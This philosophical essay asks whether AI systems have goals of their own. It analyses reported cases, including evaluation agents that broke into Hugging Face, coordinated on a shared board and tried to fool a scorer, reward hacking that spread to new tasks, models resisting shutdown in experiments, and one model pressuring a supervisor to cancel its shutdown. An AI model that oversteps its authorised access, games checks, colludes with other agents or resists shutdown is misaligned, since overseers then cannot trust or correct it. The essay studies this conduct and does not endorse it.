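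Dennett himself asks how a literal purpose could depend on a metaphorical one, and says that genes "could not be more stupid". He answers that selection can favour a design for a reason without anything representing that reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, so there was a reason for hearts long before anyone could think of it. This explains well how purposes could arise in a world that had none, but it does not make the fox's purposes someone else's. The robot's mission belongs to the sleeper because the sleeper assigned it, as one person sends another on an errand, whereas selection only caused the fox's hunger.

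Dennett also describes a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will then not have to share its food, but the chick surely does not know this. The reason may therefore belong to nobody. So with machines, showing that a goal does not belong to the maker would not be enough to show that it belongs to the machine.

Jonas's reply supports the view that the fox has goals of its own, but it does little to show that the robot lacks them. Shepherds wanted dogs that would herd, so for many generations they bred from those keenest to circle sheep. A sheepdog's urge to circle therefore comes from human purposes as surely as a torpedo's steering does. Yet the urge is the dog's own, and a bored sheepdog will round up children when nobody wants it to. So a creature's own goal can come from someone else's purpose. Jonas could still point out that the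 dog has needs and the robot has none, but that objection doesn't depend on the robot having a designer.

### What training changes

Someone who installs a thermostat chooses its reference state by turning a dial. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning chooses only the training signal, the rule that sets the numerical rewards, and doesn't write a goal into the model. Training strengthens any internal arrangement that leads to high rewards, regardless of what it would do in a new situation. This is how the CoinRun program learned to run past the coin.

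In this respect, training a model is more like breeding sheepdogs than wiring torpedoes. Like the shepherd, the developer wants something definite but can reward only what the training signal measures. If the signal measures only whether a model passed a test, a model that solved the problem gets the same reward as one that passed by tricking the grader.

According to Dennett, the philosopher Fred Dretske believed that people could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. On this view, engineers only assign functions to a machine's parts, but if the machine then learned from its surroundings, its inner states could acquire functions that no engineer had assigned.

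The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked when the learning was supposed to end and whether somebody blew a whistle. Developers often do something like this, since they stop adjusting a model before they release it. But we can know when training stopped without knowing which of several equally rewarded goals the model learned. Dennett objected that if trial and error in one lifetime could produce functions of this kind, trial and error over the history of a species could too. Jonas could accept both objections and still ask whether a learned function is any more the machine's own than an assigned one.

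Some evidence suggests that rewarded behavior spreads beyond the cases in which developers reward it. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an article in *Fortune*, describes a test in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes that let it earn the reward without doing what the task required. After repeated rewards for such shortcuts, the model was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one simulated cybersecurity exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

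### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a long task with software tools, had to attack a target program through one specified flaw. Many of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

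Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish the motive for the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software would decide whether each agent had passed. Stealing the answers seemed less important.

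The tasks help explain this. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They soon worked out the correct answers by a forbidden route. But they had read a paper about the test and assumed that the scorer would inspect the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not built any such check, so the agents could have passed at once by submitting the answers they had.

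Wijk and colleagues drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that models write as they work. They used software to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack when it was busiest, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
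| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever might turn up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The software classified about 60 per cent of these agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent as motivated mainly by solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues note that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records for some purpose other than finding a solution. They add that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and so had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

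The classification is fairly weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading and sorting. The investigators had no time to check its classification of motives in detail, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what drives its behaviour, just as people's explanations of themselves sometimes don't. One piece of evidence depends less on stated reasons. A leading agent sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the target programs, and appeared to lose interest when they found none. But its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

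Other accounts describe the motive differently. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, from November 2026, reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers were looking for reference solutions. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with this test or a similar one. Those datasets might have held either answers or clues about scoring, so the choice fits both motives. The summary in Financiarul says the agents attacked to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues partly support this. They found that the agents often reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, but very little about hiding anything from people.

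Dennett would add that when two interpretations of what something is for have equally good support, there may be no further fact to decide between them. It is too early to conclude that here, because nobody has yet reported an experiment in which the agents could get information about only the scorer or only the answers.

In August, OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, says the company first understood the break-in as a security problem but now thinks the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its headings for understanding the incident.

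The scoring gave the agents no reason to stop. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent unable to answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Let a pass count as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the chance that cheating succeeds. Admitting failure then earns 0, and trying to cheat earns p on average, which is better however small p is. With an extra penalty c for detected cheating, the average would be

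p − (1 − p) × c,

which is below zero when c is greater than p / (1 − p). If cheating works one time in ten, a penalty of just over 0.11 is enough to make honesty the better choice. If it works half the time, the penalty has to be greater than 1.

Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for what the agents did. But a missing penalty can be a reason only for a system that already acts to raise its score. Scoring a stone on how well it hides its failures would not change what the stone does.

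### A goal of the system or a fault in a tool

The agents' behaviour favours the cybernetic side, because a goal of the system explains conduct that its makers' purpose does not. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. From this alone, one would have expected an agent with an impossible task to fail or to say that it was stuck. But the agents looked for information about the scorer and tried something else when one approach failed, as one would have expected if they were after a passing score. Some tried to substitute easier targets, and others tried to alter the records of their own work.

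The impossible tasks had the same effect as moving the coin in CoinRun. An honest agent passes a solvable task by solving it, so its behaviour does not show whether its goal is to solve the task or to pass. When the task is impossible, an agent can pass only by cheating.

For days the agents worked on ways to deceive a check that did not exist and so could not have sent them any signal. This is a modern case of Taylor's missing goal-object, and it fits his desire-belief account better than it fits the 1943 definition. If the agents can be said to have beliefs at all, their false belief that the check existed explains why they did not simply hand in their answers. As with the Grail, the cybernetic account can cover this case only if the guiding signals need not come from the goal.

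One could object that OpenAI did choose the goal, since it wanted its models to pass tests and to keep trying when a task was hard. In the same way, a salesman who bribes an official to win a contract pursues his employer's end by forbidden means. This objection has some force, and it makes the incident a less clear example of an end that nobody chose. But the salesman's employer still gets the contract. OpenAI wanted passes because they would show what its models could do, and a pass that an agent got by fooling the scorer would be useless for that purpose.

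The goal of passing their own tests does not explain everything the agents did either. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents may have followed one another's requests because training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have acted from several goals, or from a goal and a habit.

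Jonas would compare the agents to a steam governor that malfunctions. If its valve sticks open, the engine may race until it breaks. The maker's purpose does not explain why the engine raced, but we would call the governor faulty rather than conclude that it wanted speed. Jonas is right that we cannot infer that a machine wanted an outcome from the fact that its makers did not. This leaves a gap in the cybernetic argument, because the agents' goal might belong to nobody, like the reason a cuckoo chick empties the nest.

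The comparison with a governor describes what happened less well. A governor with a stuck valve no longer controls the engine, and if somebody shuts off the steam, it does not look for another supply. But the agents looked for other ways when something blocked them. The thermostat with the slipped dial would suit Jonas better, because it is a faulty tool that still works as a controller. An engineer could likewise call the agents a failed product and still ascribe a goal to them in the 1943 paper's sense. The two readings then conflict only over whether that goal is the agents' own.

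Some agents also wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Jonas could answer that a model trained on human writing will produce sentences about permission without having any scruples. Such sentences usually made no difference to what the agents did. But one agent wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should avoid it, and it took no part in the attack, which is unlike anything that happens when a dial slips.

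Experiments could help to decide whether the agents had a stable goal of passing. Researchers could truthfully tell the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents then handed in their answers and left Hugging Face alone, that would support the cybernetic reading. It would gain further support if the same model, writing essays for an automated marker, began looking for information about the marker. The view that the conduct was a fault would gain support if the agents kept attacking when it could no longer affect any score, or if engineers traced the conduct to a few training exercises and could remove it by correcting them.

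The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to look for such a connection with training and to ask whether an agent would do worse things in other circumstances. METR's own investigation of the break-in covered neither question. Anthropic's test is some evidence against a narrow fault, because rewarding the model for shortcuts changed how it behaved in situations that were new to it.

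But a goal that came from training could still be the system's own, just as a sheepdog's urge to herd is its own even though people bred dogs for it. These experiments also need not change Jonas's mind. He could accept that the agents had a stable goal and still class them with the thermostat whose dial has slipped. Sachs points out that Jonas based the reality of purpose on lived experience, not on scientific explanation. Jonas therefore could not determine whether a system has a purpose by finding out which score it works towards.

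### Whether the agents "missed our goal"

In 1953 Jonas said that a light-seeking machine that swings past its light has failed to reach our goal. One can say the same of OpenAI's agents, which carried out a break-in when the company wanted to measure their ability. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also holds the makers responsible, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards, according to IBTimes UK. No court has yet ruled on those allegations, and one could decide whether the company was careless without deciding whether its agents had goals.

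Still, "it missed our goal" leaves out a good deal of this case, because it suggests that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them and failed to reach it. Suppose OpenAI revealed that it had secretly been testing whether its agents would break out. The agents would then have done what the test was meant to detect, and nobody could say that they had missed its purpose. The vending machine's mistakes changed in a similar way when it reached Panama. But the agents would have done the same things for the same reasons either way, so an explanation of their conduct has to mention something besides OpenAI's wishes.

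The agents also failed at something OpenAI never wanted them to do. By 13 July, the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer they had imagined. Jonas could still deny that this goal was the agents' own, but not by saying it belonged to the people who made them. He would have to argue that failing to reach it was no worse for the agents than a cold room is for a thermostat.

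## Whether a goal requires that something be at stake for the system

A chess program runs just as well after losing a match as after winning one. On Jonas's view, winning is not the program's own goal, because losing leaves it no worse off. Someone who judges goals by behaviour would reply that the program tried to win with every move, and that whether losing harms it is a separate question.

Several recent writers on AI agree with Jonas that a system with nothing to lose cannot have goals of its own. Some cite him, and others reach a similar view from biology or neuroscience. Their main opponents are functionalists, who think a state is a desire or a belief because of how it guides behaviour, whether or not the system is alive.

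### Jonas's argument applied to AI

From the late 1980s, many researchers hoped programs would understand their surroundings better if they had bodies with sensors and motors. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, used Jonas's critique of cybernetics to argue that such a body is not enough. They credit the tradition that began with the 1943 paper with showing that purposeful behaviour requires some form of feedback. But they think a feedback loop can steer a robot without anything mattering to the robot.

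Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. If the robot heads for water whenever the thirst input is high, they think saying that it wants to drink is at best a metaphor. The designer chose the label "thirst", and the robot, like Walter's tortoise, still exists when its energy runs out. They call this way of existing "being by being" and contrast it with an organism's "being by doing".

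Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that their claim is not logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it yields. The step from having to keep going to being concerned is therefore still a proposal, as it was in 1953. They also quote Jonas's later statement that "we impute concern" to a thing that lives by constantly regenerating itself. An observer does the imputing, so this wording has the same weakness as "may be interpreted" in the cybernetic definition.

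Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, applies the argument to software in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He cites Jonas's 1966 book for the idea of "needful freedom", which means that an organism doesn't depend on any particular matter but constantly needs some. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". He also draws Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, granting that algorithms can have purposes, and even some autonomy in choosing among tasks, but only on behalf of a person or an organisation.

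One of Jaeger's reasons is that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting how it performs, while a cell has to work constantly to keep existing. This compares a living thing with a set of instructions. A bacterium's genome sequence can also be stored in a database for years without doing any work. The fairer comparison is between a living bacterium and a running program, which uses power constantly and stops when the power fails.

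Another of Jaeger's reasons still holds after that correction. A cell reads its genes to make enzymes, and some of those enzymes read and copy the genes, whereas a running program does not build its processor. He thinks an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware, to its own specifications, to overcome this difference.

Jaeger also holds that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive. He explains most exceptions by inclusive fitness, the idea that an animal can pass on its genes by helping its relatives. That explains how bees evolved to sting bears, but stinging benefits their relatives, so they are still a problem for anyone who derives every goal from the creature's own survival.

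### What a language model lacks

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply a similar standard to language models. They mention Jonas only in a list of critics of computational theories. Their argument comes from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published in 2009. Under that definition, an agent must produce or sustain itself as a distinct individual, its norms must arise from what it needs to do so, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings.

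A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it maintains itself, needs sugar to do so and changes course by its own activity. A language model fails the condition of individuality because people and their tools maintain it. It fails the condition about norms because its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it in training, and its continued existence does not depend on giving a good answer. Barandiaran and Almendros are more lenient about the last condition. They think memory, planning and tools can make a model partly the source of what it does.

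They compare a bare language model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes to guide his later actions. The comparison shows how much a system can recover by keeping records outside itself. It also shows that poor memory is not the main obstacle to having goals, since the man has goals throughout. On their account, the model lacks anything that would make its notes matter to it.

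Barandiaran and Almendros argue partly from the fact that ChatGPT does not detect its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check. This evidence is out of date, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 repeatedly changed their methods when something failed. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that correcting an error is different from having one's own standard for what counts as an error. Jonas made the same point about the patient who spills his water.

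Their account is broader than Jonas's in that they think norms can also come from a person's habits, which sustain themselves as the person exercises them. One of them writes of wanting to make a good contribution because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. If he writes a bad paper, he has failed at being the person he takes himself to be, even though his body is as healthy as before.

If an identity can be at stake in this way, metabolism may not be the only source of goals. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that present language models lack lasting stakes, but that this may change as they acquire persistent memory, roles in organisations and long-term objectives. A model that had negotiated for one company for years might be unable to do its work without a record of its promises. Someone would still have to show that the model kept up this role by its own activity, since an office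 computer can hold the same record without having an identity to lose.

### Other routes to a similar view

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers it unlikely to appear in AI as it is now developing, but more plausible in AI that is more like a brain or a living thing. This view supports Jonas on goals only if having a goal requires consciousness. Taylor allowed that a desire can exist without being felt, so he could accept Seth's view and still ascribe a goal to an unconscious machine.

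Seth's critics raise doubts that also apply to arguments from need. Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* objects that Seth shows only that certain features of the brain could be essential to consciousness. Similarly, metabolism may explain why a rabbit has goals without being the only possible source of goals. To exclude machines, Jonas's successors need to show that goals can have no other source.

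*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which draws on Seth, argues that even goals that emerge in training are not the system's own, because training only changes patterns of information on existing hardware, whereas an embryo builds itself. On this view, an organism's drive to survive belongs to it, while an AI's apparent drive is a "calculation about survival". This gives Jonas's side an answer to the comparison with sheepdogs. Breeders influenced the dog's urges, but the dog still grew its own body and has to keep it alive.

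*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution and self-production. It calls AI "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from its users, and infers that AI has no feelings because it has no self to preserve. But where a goal came from is not enough to show whether the system pursuing it feels anything. A soldier, for example, can be afraid while carrying out his commander's orders.

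People who study life also disagree about how far being alive explains purpose. *Living systems*, written from within the tradition of autopoiesis, argues that the interaction between organisms and their surroundings does not justify the claims about purpose that writers such as Di Paolo base on it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns against treating agency as an unexplained basic property of life. Explaining a bacterium's goals only by saying that it is alive tells us little about what a machine would need to have goals.

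### Desire without need

Barandiaran and Almendros describe the functionalist view fairly before they reject it. If you read that it will rain and know that an umbrella keeps off the rain, you take your umbrella. Functionalists consider this kind of inference typical of a mind, and they hold that a language model can make it too. They don't think it matters that the model has no hand to pick up the umbrella, since it could tell somebody else to take one.

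The example leaves out the desire to stay dry. Someone who enjoys walking in the rain could have the same two beliefs and leave the umbrella at home. To show that a machine has goals, a functionalist therefore has to find something in it that works as a desire. Taylor's desire-belief account also requires this.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires, according to the leading theories of what beliefs and desires are. A language agent, in their sense, is a program that is built around a language model and records its observations, plans and aims as sentences, which it consults before it acts.

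Suppose such an agent has a stored aim of holding a party on Friday and a stored belief that the shop closes at five. It will go to the shop for decorations before five. If it learns that the shop now closes at four, it will go earlier, and if somebody deletes the party from its aims, it will not go at all. Its aim and belief can change separately, and each affects what it does, as with Ducasse's gold prospector. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in effect accept an account like Taylor's but deny that it excludes machines.

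Patrick Butlin makes a related case for reinforcement learning. He argues that systems trained this way can meet the conditions for a minimal form of agency, because they learn to act on their surroundings in ways that bring better results over time. Some also use a model of their surroundings to compare the results different actions would have, and Butlin thinks these systems can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase. They have a counterpart to the belief about results that Taylor required and the thermostat lacks.

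Beni and Friston (2024) build on Wiener's account of feedback in *Carving teleology at its joints* and propose a similar test. They distinguish systems that merely respond to present conditions from those that model what their possible actions would lead to. For the second kind, a goal is an intended future state that may never come about. The test includes the search for the Grail and excludes the weather. But they apply it to self-organising systems, so they do not say that a planning program passes merely because it plans.

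Jonas could object that a sentence in a memory file is just a set point written in English. The functionalist's best answer is that a desire can combine with many different beliefs to produce many different actions. An agent that aims to hold a party can go to the shop, invite the neighbours, or postpone the party when it hears of a storm. A thermostat's set point combines with one temperature reading to switch one furnace. This difference is real but one of degree, and Jonas would say that a system does not acquire needs by becoming more flexible in this way.

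The central disagreement is whether a desire requires a need. A dying woman may want her daughter to have her piano. Nothing further will happen to her if the piano goes to someone else, and she may know that she will never find out. Yet giving the piano to her daughter is plainly one of her goals. So someone can have a goal even if failing to achieve it would not harm their survival or even their future feelings.

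Jonas can reply that the woman could come to care about the piano only because she was already a living creature for whom things could go well or badly. This seems true of her, and probably of every creature we know to have desires. But it is a claim about how people come to have desires, so the functionalist can accept it and still ask why a desire could not arise in some other way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reverse Jonas's order of explanation, on which a creature wants things because something is at stake for it. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it satisfies their desires. If they are right, a machine that has desires has something at stake because it wants things, and it is better off when it gets them.

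The argument that a language agent cannot want to hold a party because it would lose nothing if the party were cancelled therefore begs the question. If the agent does want the party, the cancellation is itself a loss. But those who think the agent has this desire cannot use that loss as evidence for it. They have to show that the agent has the desire from how its states guide what it does, and then defend a disputed theory of wellbeing before they can conclude that failure is bad for it.

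### Robots with vulnerable bodies

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines something to lose. They noted that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Damasio regards feelings as the way a creature with a mind experiences its homeostasis, the regulation that keeps its body within the limits it needs to survive.

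Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout to register the damage. The proposal is unusual because most engineers protect a robot by making it tougher. Such a robot would have to look after its body to keep working. They thought that it might acquire an equivalent of feeling, and with it a source of motivation.

A soft robot would be a better candidate for having needs than Ashby's homeostat, because leaving its safe range would harm it. But fragility alone would not satisfy Jonas, since a wine glass is fragile and nobody thinks it cares whether it breaks. Unlike the glass, the robot can act to avoid harm, but it would be safer switched off, as would a homeostat with wires that burn out.

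An engineer could also give the robot a skin that dries and cracks unless the robot keeps pumping fluid through it. The robot would then have to stay active to preserve its body. Jonas could still reply that someone else had made the skin. If the robot also made new skin, pumps and sensors from materials it gathered, he would have little left to object to. The robot would exist by its own activity, and having a designer would not by itself settle whether it had goals, just as being bred by people does not settle whether a sheepdog has them.

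Froese and Ziemke think that nobody can simply assemble a living thing from the outside, as one assembles a robot, because it has to generate itself under suitable conditions. But they leave open whether that process must be metabolic. According to them, Varela extended the idea of self-production to any network of processes that depend on one another and together form a distinct unit. He thought the nervous system, the immune system and even social systems might be such networks.

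A definition this wide may include more than Jonas would want. Suppose a program sells translations to pay for the server it runs on, and its host will delete it if it misses a payment. The program has to keep working to exist. Suppose the owner of a second, identical program has paid for its server in advance. Both programs translate the same documents in the same way, so it is hard to believe that only the first has a goal of its own.

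Jonas could say that the bill is an arrangement between the owner and the host, while hunger is part of how a rabbit is made. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the possibility of ceasing to exist gives a creature goals only if that danger arises from the way the creature makes and maintains itself. To meet that condition, Man and Damasio's robots would have to do more than avoid damage.

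### Models that resisted being shut down

If an AI system cared about its own existence, one might expect it to resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models for such resistance. Each model had to solve a list of mathematics problems, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The experimenters counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

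The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in between 88 and 95 per cent of runs. When the experimenters told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67 per cent, and giving the instruction priority over all others reduced it to 2 per cent.

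Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, followed this up with three leading models. When they added an explanation of how to comply to the strengthened instruction, resistance disappeared entirely. It also disappeared when they told the model that it was being shut down so that they could erase it and replace it with a more capable system.

Thorstad urges caution about the original results. They come from one study of one task in which nothing serious was at stake, and most of the resistance that survived the first change of wording came from a single model. He thinks many of the results for the other twelve models are evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. Newer models may behave differently.

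Whether the models' resistance is evidence of need depends on why they resisted. *Justice After Identity* distinguishes between imitating the writing of someone who wants to survive, staying in operation because this serves an assigned objective, and experiencing one's existence as valuable. According to the paper, present research on behaviour can investigate the first two but cannot establish the third.

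A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without placing any value on its own existence. Thorstad discusses a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If p is the chance of shutdown, an agent that counts solved problems would expect

solved problems = p × (number solved if shut down) + (1 − p) × (number solved if not).

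Suppose ten problems will be solved if the agent keeps running. If it shuts down, six will be solved, or twelve if a better system takes over. The chances of shutdown in the table are invented.

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Expected total with no replacement | Expected total with a better replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tries to prevent shutdown | 0.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
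| Tries to cause shutdown | 0.9 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Because the agent cares only about how many problems are solved, it does best by preventing shutdown when nobody will take over its work and by causing shutdown when a better system will. Thornley's result depends on several assumptions, including that the agent has no preference about interfering with the button apart from the effects of doing so. Thorstad points out that an agent may also have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that may outweigh the advantage of continuing to run.

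In the follow-up experiment, the models did not resist when told that someone was about to destroy and replace them. This fits the explanation based on the task better than the one based on concern for their own existence. Such news would give a creature that feared for its existence more reason to resist, but might give less reason to an agent that wanted the problems solved. However, the news came with a strong instruction to comply, so it may just have made the users' wishes clearer.

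Compliance also doesn't prove that a system has no concern of its own. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picked something up on a walk and dropped it when he asked, even though it would have preferred to eat it. A model might similarly follow an instruction that conflicts with something else it wants, but we would need other evidence that it wants anything else.

Imitation is harder to separate from the other explanations. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes people fighting for their lives and fictional computers refusing to be switched off. In a different test, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it tried to make him cancel the plan. The situation resembles a film plot, and the model may have continued it the way such stories usually go.

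Researchers could test that explanation by giving models the same choice in settings that read less like fiction. If the models no longer resisted when the shutdown was one line in a routine maintenance schedule, imitation would look more likely. But a model that imitates could still have a goal. Children pick up many of their wants by copying other people, and those wants then guide what they do.

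Wiener could look for evidence of a goal by interfering with the system and watching what it corrects. In the mathematics test, the models had to keep running to finish the problems, so their resistance to shutdown does not show which of the two was the goal. An experimenter could let a model finish every problem and only then announce the shutdown. If it still resisted, across many different tasks, Wiener would have good grounds to say that continued operation was one of its goals. If it resisted only when there was work left, he could say that its goal was to finish the work.

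Taylor would also want to know what the model believed. In the follow-up, telling the models how to comply reduced resistance, which suggests that some of it may have come from misunderstanding the request rather than from a desire to disobey. An experimenter could test whether a model wanted to go on existing by varying its beliefs about what shutdown would do. In one version, the model would be told that shutdown would end the task but leave the model intact. In another, it would be told that shutdown would destroy it after an identical copy had taken over the task. A model that resisted only in the first version would seem to want the task finished.

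None of these experiments would settle the question for Jonas. After a shutdown, a language model's files normally remain intact on a disk, as a torpedo does in storage. Deleting the files would destroy the model, but an axe can also be destroyed, and an axe has no concern for its existence. Since the model does not have to keep remaking itself to exist, Jonas could deny that it was concerned for its existence even if it had resisted shutdown in every run.
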